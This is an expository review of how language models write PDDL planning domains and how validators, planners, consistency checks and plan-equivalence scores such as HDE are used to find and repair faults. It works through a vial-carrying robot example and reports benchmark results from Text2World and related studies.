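# Refining planning domains written by language models with feedback from validators, planners and environments

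## Planning domains and the faults that can be written into them

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with finding, in advance, a sequence of actions that leads from a present situation to a desired one. A *planner* is a program that searches for such a sequence. It works in any setting for which someone supplies a *planning domain*, a formal description of what must hold before each action can happen and what each action changes. Researchers mostly write domains in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues devised in 1998, mainly so that entrants to a planning competition could use the same files.

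Writing a planning domain takes someone who understands both the notation and the setting. Lin, Grastien and colleagues (2025), in *Told You That Will Not Work*, say this is why planning is rarely applied outside academia. Oswald, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators*, list the task among the few in AI planning that still need manual labor. Language models can now turn a plain English description into PDDL that looks right, but it is often wrong. In May 2023, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues, in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, had GPT-4 write 41 actions for three domains. Graduate students who knew PDDL found 59 errors. Three were syntax errors, and the other 56 were factual errors, such as a missing precondition or effect. Three years later, Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in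 *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, still described domains written by language models as often correct in syntax but flawed in meaning.

The students in the 2023 experiment also corrected the factual errors. Newer methods try to do without such an expert. Programs test the draft, and the language model is asked to improve it using their output.

### A robot that carries vials

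A small example is enough to show how domains work and how they go wrong. A laboratory has two rooms and a robot with one gripper. The robot can move between the rooms, pick up a vial, put it down, and cap it. It needs a free hand to cap a vial and a free hand to pick one up. A laboratory rule adds that the robot may pick up only capped vials. The hardware does not enforce the rule, since the gripper closes on an uncapped vial just as well. (The example is a relative of Gripper, a standard test domain in which robots carry balls from room to room.)

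In PDDL the domain looks like this:

```
(define (domain vials)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types room vial)
  (:predicates
    (robot-at ?r - room)
    (vial-at ?v - vial ?r - room)
    (holding ?v - vial)
    (hand-free)
    (capped ?v - vial))

  (:action move
    :parameters (?from ?to - room)
    :precondition (robot-at ?from)
    :effect (and (robot-at ?to) (not (robot-at ?from))))

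  (:action cap
    :parameters (?v - vial ?r - room)
    :precondition (and (robot-at ?r) (vial-at ?v ?r) (hand-free))
    :effect (capped ?v))

  (:action pick
    :parameters (?v - vial ?r - room)
    :precondition (and (robot-at ?r) (vial-at ?v ?r)
                       (hand-free) (capped ?v))
    :effect (and (holding ?v)
                 (not (vial-at ?v ?r)) (not (hand-free))))

  (:action drop
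    :parameters (?v - vial ?r - room)
    :precondition (and (robot-at ?r) (holding ?v))
    :effect (and (vial-at ?v ?r) (hand-free)
                 (not (holding ?v)))))
```

The *predicates* are the properties and relations that the domain can express. Names that start with a question mark are variables. Each action is a *schema*, which becomes a concrete action when actual rooms and vials replace its variables. The *precondition* lists what must hold before the action, and the *effect* lists what the action makes true or, under `not`, false.

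The domain names no particular vial and no particular task. Those go into a second file, the *problem*:

```
(define (problem two-vials)
  (:domain vials)
  (:objects room-a room-b - room  v1 v2 - vial)
  (:init (robot-at room-a) (hand-free)
         (vial-at v1 room-a) (vial-at v2 room-a))
  (:goal (and (vial-at v1 room-b) (vial-at v2 room-b))))
```

The problem lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. Facts absent from the initial state are false, so both vials start uncapped. The goal is only that the vials end up in the other room. It does not mention caps because the laboratory's rule governs only how the robot handles a vial. A different task, such as one with five vials or a robot that starts elsewhere, needs a new problem file but uses the same domain, so an error in the domain affects every task that uses it.

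### States, actions and plans

A *state* is the set of facts that are true at a moment. The simplest rule for getting from one state to the next comes from STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built at the Stanford Research Institute in 1971, and most later notations build on it. Each concrete action $a$ has three sets of facts: its preconditions $pre(a)$, the facts it adds $add(a)$, and the facts it deletes $del(a)$. The action is applicable in state $s$ if every precondition is in the state, that is, if $pre(a) \subseteq s$. Applying it produces the new state

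$$s' = (s \setminus del(a)) \cup add(a).$$

The rule first removes the deleted facts and then inserts the added ones. For example, after the robot has capped both vials in room A, the state contains six facts: the robot is in room A, its hand is free, both vials are in room A, and both have caps. These include all four preconditions of picking up `v1`. The action removes `(vial-at v1 room-a)` and `(hand-free)` and adds `(holding v1)`, which leaves five facts. The second vial is still in room A because no effect mentions it. Since everything persists unless an effect changes it, when the writer of a domain forgets an effect, the rule carries the old value forward and the computation continues without an error.

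If an action both deletes and adds the same fact, the fact ends up true because deletions are applied before additions. Language models sometimes write such actions. Guan and colleagues found that GPT-4, modeling a robot that mashes food in a blender, listed as effects both that the food is in the receptacle and that it is not.

Many versions of the formalism also allow negative preconditions, which are facts that must be absent. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) defines an action as applicable when the state contains all of its positive preconditions and none of its negative ones. The transition rule stays the same.

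A *plan* is a sequence of actions in which each action is applicable in the state that the previous ones produced, and after which every goal fact holds. For the two vials this is one:

```
1  (cap v1 room-a)
2  (cap v2 room-a)
3  (pick v1 room-a)
4  (move room-a room-b)
5  (drop v1 room-b)
6  (move room-b room-a)
7  (pick v2 room-a)
8  (move room-a room-b)
9  (drop v2 room-b)
```

No shorter plan exists, because each vial must be capped, picked up and put down, which takes six actions, and a robot with one gripper must cross between the rooms three times. Six plans have this length. The robot can take either vial first, and it can cap both vials before it leaves, in either order, or cap the second when it comes back.

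A planner takes the two files and returns a plan or an error. *Leveraging Environment Interaction for Automated PDDL Translation and Planning* (Mahdavi, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) lists three reasons for an error: the search found no plan, a file contains a syntax error, or the domain and the problem do not fit together. A *plan validator*, which has an easier job, takes a plan along with the two files, applies the transition rule step by step, and checks that every action is applicable and that the goal holds at the end. Most work on generated domains uses the validator VAL, by Richard Howey and Derek Long. Mahdavi and colleagues distinguish validation from a weaker check, which tests only whether a sequence is executable. The first eight steps above pass the weaker check but fail validation because the robot is still holding `v2`.

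Both programs use only the two files. The nine steps a planner returns solve the problem as the files describe it. The robot can carry them out if the files describe the laboratory correctly, but a language model can make mistakes in that description.

### The repair loop

The methods that try to remove those mistakes automatically differ considerably in detail but share a form. A person describes the setting in ordinary language, and the model writes a first draft, $D_0$. A testing program runs on the draft and, if something goes wrong, produces a message about it. The model receives this message, usually together with the earlier conversation, and writes $D_1$. The cycle repeats until the tests produce no more messages or the loop reaches a limit on the number of rounds. *LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025), a survey of roughly 80 papers, describes an early version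 of this pattern as generate, test and critique.

The 2026 pipeline of Oswald and colleagues, for example, starts from a description that contains a general account of the domain, an explanation of some of its predicates, and a paragraph on each action. The model writes one action at a time. For each, it receives a list of the types and predicates used so far and an instruction to prefer those to new ones. If a parser cannot read an action, the pipeline sends the model the error message and asks it to retry, and the run ends after five failed attempts. The finished actions make up the first draft of the domain. The pipeline then tests each full draft, for instance by checking plans that are known to work. In the simplest variant, it picks one of the resulting messages at random, appends it to the conversation and asks for a new domain. The run stops when no failing plan remains or after 15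 steps, counting syntax repairs. Another variant keeps a tree of drafts, so the next revision need not start from a bad one.

The methods differ most in where the messages come from. Guan and colleagues use a validator for syntax and people for everything else. Smirnov, Joublin and colleagues (2024), in *Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models*, run automated consistency checks during generation to reduce how much a person has to correct, but they say that such checks cannot guarantee a correct model. Mahdavi and colleagues object that expert feedback is not always reliable and does not scale. They replace the expert with an *environment*, which is the simulator, software or physical setting in which the actions take place, and let the model learn from which actions the environment accepts.

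A refinement loop that stops at its round limit leaves a draft with known defects. The draft deserves more trust if the loop stops because the tests report no more errors, but how much more depends on which faults those tests can expose.

### Six faults

A *generated domain* is the domain the model has written, at any stage of repair. The *intended domain* is the domain that states what the requester means, including rules about what the robot must not do. Usually nobody has written the intended domain down, which is why a model is used to generate one.

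A domain allows an action sequence for a given problem if each action is applicable when its turn comes. A generated domain is *over-permissive* if, for some problem, it allows a sequence that the intended domain forbids, and *over-restrictive* if, for some problem, it forbids a sequence that the intended domain allows. A domain can be both over-permissive and over-restrictive.

Lin and colleagues, who planted errors in standard domains for an experiment, sorted single edits into those that relax a domain and those that restrict it. Deleting a precondition, deleting a negative effect or adding a positive effect relaxes the domain. Adding a precondition, adding a negative effect or deleting a positive effect restricts it. They offer this as an intuition, but there is a short proof for domains like the vial one, in which preconditions and goals only require facts to be true. If state $t$ contains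 every fact in state $s$, then any action applicable in $s$ is applicable in $t$, and the state it produces from $t$ contains every fact in the state it produces from $s$. So an edit that leaves more facts true, or requires fewer of them, can never block a sequence that ran before. The argument fails for domains with negative preconditions, because an extra fact can block an action.

Six faults in the vial domain will serve as test cases.

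| Fault | What is wrong in the generated domain | What would mend it |
|---|---|---|
| A | `pick` has the precondition `(gripper-empty)`, a predicate that the domain does not declare | Put `(hand-free)` in its place |
| B | `drop` lacks the effect `(hand-free)` | Add the effect |
| C | `pick` lacks the precondition `(hand-free)` | Add the precondition |
| D | `pick` lacks the precondition `(capped ?v)` | Add the precondition |
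| E | `drop` has the extra precondition `(capped ?v)` | Remove the precondition |
| F | No predicate records that a vial has grown too warm to use | Declare one and use it in the actions |

Fault A is a naming error that is easy to make when a model writes one action at a time. A human reader can see that `gripper-empty` and `hand-free` mean the same thing, but `gripper-empty` is undeclared and has no formal meaning. Until someone replaces or declares it, the set of action sequences the domain allows is undefined. Replacing it with `hand-free` is the better fix. If `gripper-empty` is declared but no initial state or effect ever makes it true, the file is well-formed but the robot can never pick anything up.

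Fault B makes the domain over-restrictive because the robot's hand stays occupied permanently after the first pick. The nine-step plan fails at step 7, where `pick` requires a free hand.

Fault C lets the robot hold both vials at once. The robot caps them, picks up one and then the other, crosses the room once and puts both down. This plan satisfies the goal in seven steps, but no robot with one gripper could carry it out. Fault D also shortens the job to seven steps, by letting the robot skip capping the vials. The robot could carry out every step of this plan, but the laboratory forbids it. Both domains are over-permissive, and each lacks a single precondition of the same action, though the one missing under fault C is a fact about the hardware and the one missing under fault D is a rule that people made.

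Faults also interact. Lin and colleagues built a flawed version of Gripper that combines faults B and C by removing the free-gripper predicate from the preconditions of `pick` and the effects of `drop`. This only makes their domain more permissive, since every plan for the correct version still works. The same two faults make the vial domain both over-permissive and over-restrictive. The robot can carry two vials at once, but it can no longer come back and cap the second one, because `cap` still requires a free hand and `drop` never restores it.

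Fault E is harmless in the two-vial problem. The robot picks up only capped vials and has no way to uncap them, so the extra precondition always holds when it is about to put a vial down. Guan and colleagues found a similar redundancy when GPT-4 required an object to be `pickupable` in an action that already required the robot to be holding it, and their annotators marked it as a minor issue that affected only conciseness. In other problems, the extra precondition can make the domain over-restrictive. For example, if a technician places an uncapped vial in the gripper before the robot starts, the intended domain lets the robot put it down, but the domain with fault E never does. If the domain also has fault D, the robot can pick up an uncapped vial but can never release it. Since the goal requires both vials to be standing in room B, every successful plan must cap each vial before picking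 it up. For the two-vial problem, the domain with both faults therefore has exactly the same plans as the domain with neither.

Fault F is already present in the PDDL printed above. The vials hold samples that spoil if they stay out of cold storage too long, and the requester has no use for a spoiled one. A fuller domain would declare a predicate `(too-warm ?v)`, problem files would list it for any spoiled vial, and `pick` would require its absence. Both vials in the example are cold, so the nine-step plan is valid in either domain. If a third vial has been sitting in room A since the morning, the printed domain allows the robot to cap it and carry it across, and the intended domain does not. The printed domain is therefore over-permissive, but F needs a different kind of repair from B to E. Bavandpour and Bercher define an atomic repair as adding or removing one precondition or effect, positive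 or negative, built from the domain's existing predicates. Each of B, C, D and E can be fixed with one such repair. No number of them can fix F, because a fresh vial and a spoiled one in the same place with the same cap produce the same state, and no precondition over the existing predicates can distinguish them.

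## When a generated domain counts as correct

To decide whether a repair loop has removed such faults, an experimenter needs a standard of correctness. Many experiments use a *reference domain*, which a person wrote and which the experiment treats as correct. Work on generated domains relies on at least five different standards:

- The text of the generated domain matches the text of the reference.
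- Its components match, meaning its predicates and the parameters, preconditions and effects of each action.
- A planner succeeds with it on a set of tasks.
- It behaves like the reference, so the same plans are valid in both.
- It agrees with what the requester meant.

Any two of these can disagree. Suppose the PDDL printed above is the reference and a model's version differs from it by a single fault. The text score is 1 − d/L, where d is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one file into the other and L is the length of the longer file in characters. The reference has about 940 characters, and faults B, C, D and E each change 12 of them, so all four score 0.987. The component score is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of generated items that are in the reference) and recall (the share of reference items that the model generated). Under fault D, `pick`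 keeps three of its four preconditions, so its precision is 1, its recall is 3/4 and its F1 score is 6/7. The average F1 score over the four actions is 0.964.

| Generated domain | Text | Component with the fault | Planner solves the two-vial problem | Same plans as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault B: `drop` never frees the hand | 0.987 | 0.950 | No | No |
| Fault D: `pick` does not require a cap | 0.987 | 0.964 | Yes | No |
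| Fault E: `drop` requires a cap | 0.987 | 0.950 | Yes | Yes, if the gripper starts empty |
| Copy with the actions in another order | Below 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Exact copy | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Faults B and D have the same text score, but a planner can solve the two-vial problem with D and not with B. The shortest solutions with D skip the caps, so solving the problem does not mean that the domain behaves like the reference. D breaks the laboratory's rule, while fault E changes nothing as long as the gripper starts empty, yet E has the lower component score. The exact copy gets a perfect score in every column, but it also has fault F, so it lets the robot deliver a spoiled vial, which is not what the requester meant.

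### Scores that compare files

*Text2World* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 103 domains with written descriptions. It scores language models on the text similarity and individual components of the domains they generate, because judging a domain by whether planning with it succeeds makes it hard to identify what went wrong. The results also show that text similarity alone is weak evidence that a domain is correct. On its first attempts, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 produced no domain that passed the syntax check, yet its text similarity was 83.6 percent, close to the highest score of any model, 84.7 percent.

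Component scores are more informative, but they still count harmless differences as errors. Hu and colleagues sorted Claude 3.5 Sonnet's semantic errors by hand into four categories, one of which was for domains that differ from the reference in form but not in meaning. No model's component scores exceed its share of valid files, which suggests that the published averages count invalid files as zero. If so, the averages mix invalid files with errors in valid ones, and DeepSeek-R1's score of 57.6 percent for preconditions corresponds to about 80 percent among its valid files.

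Oswald and colleagues had tried a simpler measure in 2024, the *action reconstruction error*. It counts the predicates that appear in only one of two versions of an action, summed over preconditions, added facts and deleted facts. Faults B, C, D and E all have an error of 1. Oswald and colleagues consider this measure a poor one because some additions leave an action's meaning unchanged. For example, an action may list as an effect a fact that it already requires and that never changes.

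Text similarity can fall even as domains improve. *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models* (Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu) tested three generation methods with nine models on the Text2World benchmark. For the method that writes a whole domain at once, up to three rounds of correction raised the average share of valid files from 32.4 to 87.0 percent, while text similarity dropped from 78.8 to 72.9 percent.

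### Success on tasks

*On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) checks only the final plan instead of comparing files, because PDDL may allow more than one way to formalize the same setting. Of its two measures, *solvability* is the share of generated files for which a planner finds a plan, and *correctness* is the share of plans that also work in the reference files.

A planner can find a plan only because the problem is badly written. *PDDL-ART* (2026), which describes a system that derives PDDL from demonstrations of robot tasks, counts an empty plan as feasible. An empty plan means the goal already held at the start, which is usually a sign of such a mistake, so the evaluation reports the number of empty plans separately. It also scores whether a plan fits the demonstrated task, but the system cannot use that score to correct itself.

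Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used three criteria in *SPAR* to evaluate generated domains for drones. *Executability* is the share of problems that a planner solves. *Feasibility* is the share of plans from the generated domain that run in the reference domain, and *interpretability* is the share of reference plans that run in the generated domain. They tested 30 domains with nine problems each, after fixing by hand any syntax errors that the automated loop had left. Their best method solved 257 of the 270 problems (95.19 percent). They caution that solving a problem does not make the plan meaningful or executable by a robot in the reference domain. Adding step-by-step reasoning to a basic prompt raised GPT-4.1-mini's executability but slightly lowered its feasibility and interpretability.

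Interpretability was consistently higher than feasibility. Reference plans mostly worked in the generated domains, while plans found in the generated domains failed more often in the reference domains. Missing preconditions in the generated domains would produce this pattern.

### Comparing plans in both directions

The two plan checks in *SPAR* follow *heuristic domain equivalence* (HDE), which Oswald and colleagues introduced in 2024. In nine existing domains, they had a language model write a replacement for one action at a time and left the others unchanged. The model received the domain's predicates, an explanation of each, and a short description of the action. For two simple problems per domain, a planner produced up to 100 of the shortest plans in both the original and the modified domain, and VAL checked the plans from each domain in the other.

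They put each result into the first of four classes that applied:

1. *Syntax error*: the parser cannot read the action.
2. *Semantic error*: the action parses but does not fit the domain, for example because a predicate has the wrong number of arguments.
3. *Different domain*: the planner finds no plan, or a plan from one version fails in the other.
4. *Heuristically equivalent domain*: every sampled plan passes in both directions.

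The best of the seven models, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, wrote an action that parsed and fitted the domain in 94 percent of attempts, but only 25 percent were heuristically equivalent. The planner found no plan in 44 percent of attempts. Each attempt involved writing one action in an otherwise correct domain, so the rate for whole domains would presumably be lower.

For their 2026 pipeline, Oswald and colleagues turned this yes-or-no verdict into a score. For a given problem, let $R$ be the set of plans sampled with the reference domain and $R_{ok}$ the plans in $R$ that are also valid in the generated domain. Let $G$ be the set of plans sampled with the generated domain and $G_{ok}$ the plans in $G$ that are also valid in the reference. The score for the problem is the average of two shares:

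$$\text{HDE} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{|R_{ok}|}{|R|} + \frac{|G_{ok}|}{|G|}\right).$$

The second fraction counts as 0 if the planner finds no plan with the generated domain. The domain's score is the average over all problems. If all 10 reference plans are valid in the generated domain and 5 of 20 generated plans are valid in the reference domain, the score is $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 0.25) = 0.625$.

The first fraction falls when the generated domain blocks a step of a reference plan or predicts that the plan misses its goal, so a low value suggests that the domain is too restrictive. The second falls when the generated domain accepts plans that the reference rejects, which suggests that it is too permissive. In the numerical example, the generated domain accepts every sampled reference plan but also 15 plans that it should reject. For the vial robot, if the sample contains only the shortest plans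 for the two-vial problem, fault D gives 6 of 6 and 0 of 2, for a score of 0.5. Fault E scores 1, and fault B scores 0 because no reference plan works and the planner finds no other plan.

The average of the two fractions does not show which one is low. A score of 0.5 can mean that all plans pass in one direction and none in the other, or that half pass in each. In the 2026 experiments, GPT-5-nano's domains for a checkers setting averaged 50 percent under one form of feedback, with a standard error of zero over 20 runs. The simplest explanation is that one fraction was always 1 and the other always 0, but readers cannot tell from the published score which was which.

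A perfect score means only that the domains agree on the sampled plans. In 2026 the sample was at most 100 plans from each domain for each of five problems. One failed plan proves that two domains differ, but passing plans cannot prove that they are equivalent. Nor does it always help to sample more plans for the same problem. A vial domain with both faults D and E has exactly the same plans for the two-vial problem as the reference, so it would score 1 however many plans the planner supplied. A problem whose goal is only to hold `v1` would expose the difference, because the faulty domain lets the robot pick up the uncapped vial immediately. (Mahdavi and colleagues use a related score that compares random executable sequences, which need not reach a goal.)

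### Proving that two domains are equivalent

Some domains can be proved equivalent. *D-VAL* (Shrinah, Long and Eder, 2021) calls two domains *functionally equivalent* if they can solve the same problems for any set of objects, even if the plans differ. The tool removes actions that a sequence of other actions can replace, then uses a constraint solver to look for a matching between the predicates of the two domains. It confirmed equivalence in under 43 seconds for every domain examined in the paper, but it cannot disprove equivalence if a domain contains two actions with the same effects.

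Shrinah and colleagues deliberately relaxed an older definition, by Shoeeb and McCluskey (2011), that also requires every valid plan in one domain to be valid in the other. HDE approximates the older definition. The choice between the two matters for the vial robot. Whenever the domain with fault D lets the robot pick up a vial, the reference lets it cap the vial and then pick it up, because `cap` requires exactly what the faulty `pick` requires. The two domains therefore solve the same problems if goals only require facts to be true. In that case, the domain with fault D counts as correct under the relaxed definition, even though it breaks the laboratory's rule. The domain with fault E fails the relaxed definition because of problems that start with an uncapped vial in the gripper.

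### Measures that share a name

Tantakoun and colleagues note that the field has no consensus on how to assess generated domains. Even on the same benchmark, scores with the same name may not be comparable. *Agent2World* (2025) calculates text similarity on Text2World by dividing the edit distance by the length of the longer file, as in the vial example above. Tantakoun and colleagues divide it by the sum of both lengths, which raises Fault D's score from 0.987 to 0.994. If replacing a character counts as one edit, their formula also gives any two files of equal length a score of at least 0.5, even if the files have nothing in common.

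The share of valid files also depends on the checker and its messages. Tantakoun and colleagues replaced the original syntax checker with one that gives more detailed errors, and reported that 93.0 percent of DeepSeek-R1's files were valid after correction, compared with 89.1 percent in the original benchmark. They also added worked examples to the prompt, so the checker may not account for the whole difference.

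Other terms change meaning from one work to the next:

| Term | Where | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Executability | Hu and colleagues, *Agent2World* | A file that PDDL tools accept |
| Executability | Huang and colleagues | A problem for which a planner finds a plan |
| Feasibility | *PDDL-ART* | A problem for which a planner finds a plan, even an empty one |
| Feasibility | Huang and colleagues | A generated plan that runs in the reference domain |
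| Forward direction | Oswald and colleagues (2026) | A reference plan that is valid in the generated domain |
| Forward direction | Huang and colleagues | A generated plan that runs in the reference domain |

Tantakoun and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks use stricter semantic measures, such as HDE, but say that checking so many plans limits the size of a benchmark.

### Whether the reference is right

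HDE, like the text and component scores, assumes that the reference is correct. In 2024 Oswald and colleagues acknowledged that this assumption was stronger than those in earlier work, but accepted it because it allowed fully automated evaluation. The references in Text2World came from public repositories and planning competitions. Hu and colleagues filtered 1,801 files by syntax, similarity and size, then removed more low-quality domains by hand. Six computer science graduates wrote descriptions of the domains, and two experts checked them. Since the descriptions were based on the domains, a mistake in a domain could easily carry over into its description. Someone requesting a domain instead starts with a need and writes a description of it. In their 2025 survey, Tantakoun and colleagues say it remains uncertain whether files that parse and can be solved match human goals.

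If the reference is wrong, a better domain can get a worse score. Suppose the reference has fault D, and a model given a description of the laboratory's rule includes the missing precondition. Neither of the reference's two shortest plans for the two-vial problem works in the model's domain, while all six of the model's shortest plans work in the reference, so the correct domain scores 0.5.

If the reference has fault F and the model improves on it by adding the predicate `too-warm`, the model's F1 score for predicates falls to 0.909, because the reference has only five of the model's six predicates. The model's HDE stays at 1, because problem files written for the reference cannot list a spoiled vial, so the new precondition never blocks a step.

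Even a correct reference may not be the only acceptable domain. Harmless extra preconditions do not lower HDE on ordinary problems, but the two domains must share their action names and the predicates that appear in the problem files, or plans from one cannot run in the other. If a model split `drop` into one action that lowers the vial and another that releases it, the result could describe the robot correctly, but no reference plan for the two-vial problem would run in it. The method of Shrinah and colleagues does not cover such splits either, because it requires both domains to have the same number of predicates.

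## What parsers and static checks expose

The least demanding tests of a generated domain use only its files. A *parser* converts the text into structured actions, preconditions and effects, and reports an error if the text breaks PDDL's grammar. A *static check* looks for inconsistencies in that structure, such as an undeclared name, without searching for a plan. Neither needs a reference domain, an environment or an expert.

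### From missing headers to impossible goals

The simplest errors are in parentheses and keywords. Hu and colleagues show a case where a model wrote six actions for a floor-cleaning robot but left out the domain's opening line. The parser failed at the first word, so its error message didn't cover the rest of the file. More thorough checks compare different parts of the files with each other.

| What the check looks for | A published message | The edit it prompts | Source |
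|---|---|---|---|
| Broken structure | "mismatched input ':action' expecting 'define'" | Put the actions inside a domain definition | Hu and colleagues |
| Undeclared names | "The predicate 'Y' has not been defined" | Define the predicate | Smirnov and colleagues |
| Missing arguments | "The predicate 'Y' has no parameters" | Add parameters or remove the predicate | Smirnov and colleagues |
| Arguments of the wrong type | "parameters used in the predicate 'X' do not match the definition" | Use parameters of the right type or create a new predicate | Smirnov and colleagues |
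| True-or-false facts used as numbers | "is a predicate but should be a function" | Use a numeric function instead | Huang and colleagues |
| Initial facts that no action needs | "not present in the preconditions of any action" | Remove the fact, add it to a precondition, or create an action that needs it | Smirnov and colleagues |
| Goals that no action can produce | "The goal predicate 'Y' is not present in the effect of any action" | Change the goal, add the effect, or create an action that has it | Smirnov and colleagues |

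A type check can only tell arguments apart if their types differ. In the vial domain, `(vial-at ?r ?v)` has a room where a vial belongs, so the check rejects it. If `move` required the robot to be at `?to` instead of `?from`, the check would accept it, because both are rooms. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* reports that open models often made this kind of error, swapping the parameters in the preconditions of `stack`, an action that puts one block on another. Every object in that domain is a block, so a type check could not detect the swap.

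Predicates that no action can change need a more careful check, because many are legitimate. For example, the connections between places on a map never change, but the initial state has to list them. Such a predicate is suspicious only if an action requires it and the initial state lacks it.

### The checks applied to the vial domain

The check for undeclared names catches Fault A, the undeclared predicate `gripper-empty`. The suggested edit, defining the predicate, makes the file valid, but the robot can never pick anything up. The checks on the goal and on unneeded initial facts also pass, because `drop` produces `vial-at` and each initial fact is a precondition of some action. To find the problem, a check must detect that `pick` requires `gripper-empty` but neither the initial state nor any action provides it.

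The checks in the table miss the other five faults in the two-vial problem:

- **Fault B**, where `drop` never frees the hand, leaves every name declared and every argument correctly typed. A stricter check could look for facts that some action deletes and no action adds. It would flag `hand-free`, but it would also flag a correct domain in which the robot uses up a disposable seal.
- **Fault C**, where `pick` does not require a free hand, leaves `hand-free` in use because `cap` still requires it.
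- **Fault D**, where `pick` does not require a cap, leaves `capped` as an effect that no action needs. None of the checks looks for unneeded effects.
- **Fault E**, where `drop` requires a cap, adds a condition that `cap` can satisfy.
- **Fault F** leaves nothing to compare, because neither file mentions temperature.

A different problem file can expose fault D. If one vial starts with a cap, the initial state contains a `capped` fact that no action requires, and the check reports it. One of the three suggested edits is to add the fact to a precondition, which repairs the fault if the model chooses `pick`. Another is to delete the fact from the initial state, which removes the message but leaves the fault. If the domain also has fault E, the check reports nothing, because `drop` now requires `capped`.

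### A correction loop built on consistency checks

Smirnov and colleagues tested how well a language model can write planning domains with the help of such checks. In their pipeline, GPT-4 first expands a short goal, such as preparing a pizza, into a text with an initial state, a goal, and a sequence of actions with their preconditions and effects. It then writes the domain and the problem in one JSON object, where actions look like function signatures, and an ordinary program translates this object into PDDL. Training data contains far more JSON than PDDL, so writing JSON avoids many punctuation errors and leaves the correction rounds for inconsistencies.

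The checks cover 15 kinds of error. For each error, the model receives a description, the error's location and one or more suggested edits, then rewrites the whole object. Three kinds made up 78 percent of the errors found: arguments of the wrong type, parameters missing from an action's signature, and types or undefined names in place of parameters. Undeclared predicates, like the one in fault A, made up 1.6 percent. The checks for unneeded initial facts and impossible goals together found another 1.6 percent. About 3 percent were uncapitalized type names, which break a rule of the JSON format but not of PDDL.

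Smirnov and colleagues ran the pipeline five times on each of five domains. Gripper started with an average of 11 errors and needed 2.4 rounds. Tyreworld, a domain about changing tires, started with 119 and needed 9.4. The loop removed every error it could detect in all but one of the 25 runs, a Tyreworld run. The goal was still unreachable in one run of a household domain and four runs of Tyreworld, so at least four of these five runs had passed every consistency check.

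A final stage, the reachability analysis, looks for the causes. It has three parts:

1. The planner Fast Downward translates the files and lists actions and predicates that can never come into play.
2. A comparison of preconditions with effects finds predicates that no action changes. If the initial state lacks one of these or gives it the wrong type, the analysis names the action that it blocks.
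3. If the planner finds a plan, the analysis lists the actions that the plan does not use.

The second part would find the badly repaired version of fault A. The first would miss fault B, because Fast Downward ignores deleted facts when it works out which actions are reachable, so the robot's hand stays free in that calculation. The third hints at fault D, because the shortest plans never use `cap`. But an unused action can be harmless, since a different problem may need it. In the pizza and Logistics domains, every run produced a plan, but the plans used only about half of the actions.

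Smirnov and colleagues used the results of this analysis to improve the earlier stages by hand and did not feed them back to the model. They did not compare the finished domains with references, and they left a person to check semantic correctness. In the cases they sampled, correcting the files by hand took minutes, compared with hours for writing them from scratch.

### Files that parse and files that are right

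Text2World, a benchmark by Hu and colleagues, gives the model a general description of a domain, an explanation of each predicate and a short description of each action. The action descriptions deliberately omit preconditions and effects, so the model has to infer them. A parser called Tarski checks the domain the model writes, and the model gets up to three attempts to correct it using the parser's messages. Two of the 103 domains serve as worked examples in some experiments, and the other 101 are the test set.

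Correction raised the share of valid files much more than the scores for preconditions:

| Model | Valid files, % | Precondition score, % | Score of files valid at first, % | Score of files made valid by correction, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3 → 89.1 | 57.6 → 65.0 | 80 | 44 |
| GPT-4o | 60.4 → 75.2 | 49.3 → 56.4 | 82 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.4 → 79.2 | 45.1 → 58.6 | 80 | 59 |
| o3-mini | 54.5 → 84.2 | 36.8 → 50.4 | 68 | 46 |
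| GPT-4o-mini | 48.5 → 72.3 | 34.9 → 47.5 | 72 | 53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.5 → 64.4 | 37.4 → 44.0 | 82 | 35 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published scores. The calculations assume, as before, that invalid files score zero, and also that correction doesn't change valid files. For DeepSeek-R1, correction added 16.8 points to the share of valid files and 7.4 points to the precondition score, so the newly valid files averaged about 44 percent on preconditions (7.4/16.8). For all six models, the repaired files scored lower on preconditions than the files that needed no repair. Difficult domains probably cause more parser errors and more precondition errors, but a model may also drop correct conditions while trying to fix parser errors. The published averages are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

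Hu and colleagues also tried descriptions that spell out the preconditions and effects in words. GPT-4o produced the same share of valid files as before, 60.4 percent at first and 75.2 percent after correction, but its precondition score after correction rose to 65.1 percent, from 56.4 percent with the earlier descriptions. The parser did not detect this improvement in the domains' contents.

A manual inspection of 101 domains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote after seeing two worked examples found that 12 had syntax errors, 65 had semantic errors and 24 were correct. This means 27 percent of the domains that parsed were correct, which slightly understates their quality because about a tenth of the semantic errors were harmless differences in form. More than half of the semantic errors were omissions or mistakes in the model of the world, mostly in preconditions and effects.

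The drone domains of Huang and colleagues also show that syntax can improve when meaning does not. Their checker examines each action as the model writes it. With a basic prompt, GPT-4.1-mini made 41 syntax errors across 30 domains. Adding step-by-step reasoning reduced this to 32 but slightly lowered the domains' agreement with the references.

### Which models fail on syntax

How much a parser can help depends on the model. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, first posted in December 2024 and extended in 2025, had models write both the domain and the problem file. Its error analysis sampled 20 failures per model in each of two settings. Open models failed mostly on syntax. On Blocksworld, a domain about stacking blocks, all 20 sampled failures of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 were syntax errors. Models repeatedly wrote `preconditions` instead of the keyword `precondition`.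 Model size does not fully explain the syntax errors, since they made up only 3 of the 20 sampled failures of the smaller, 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

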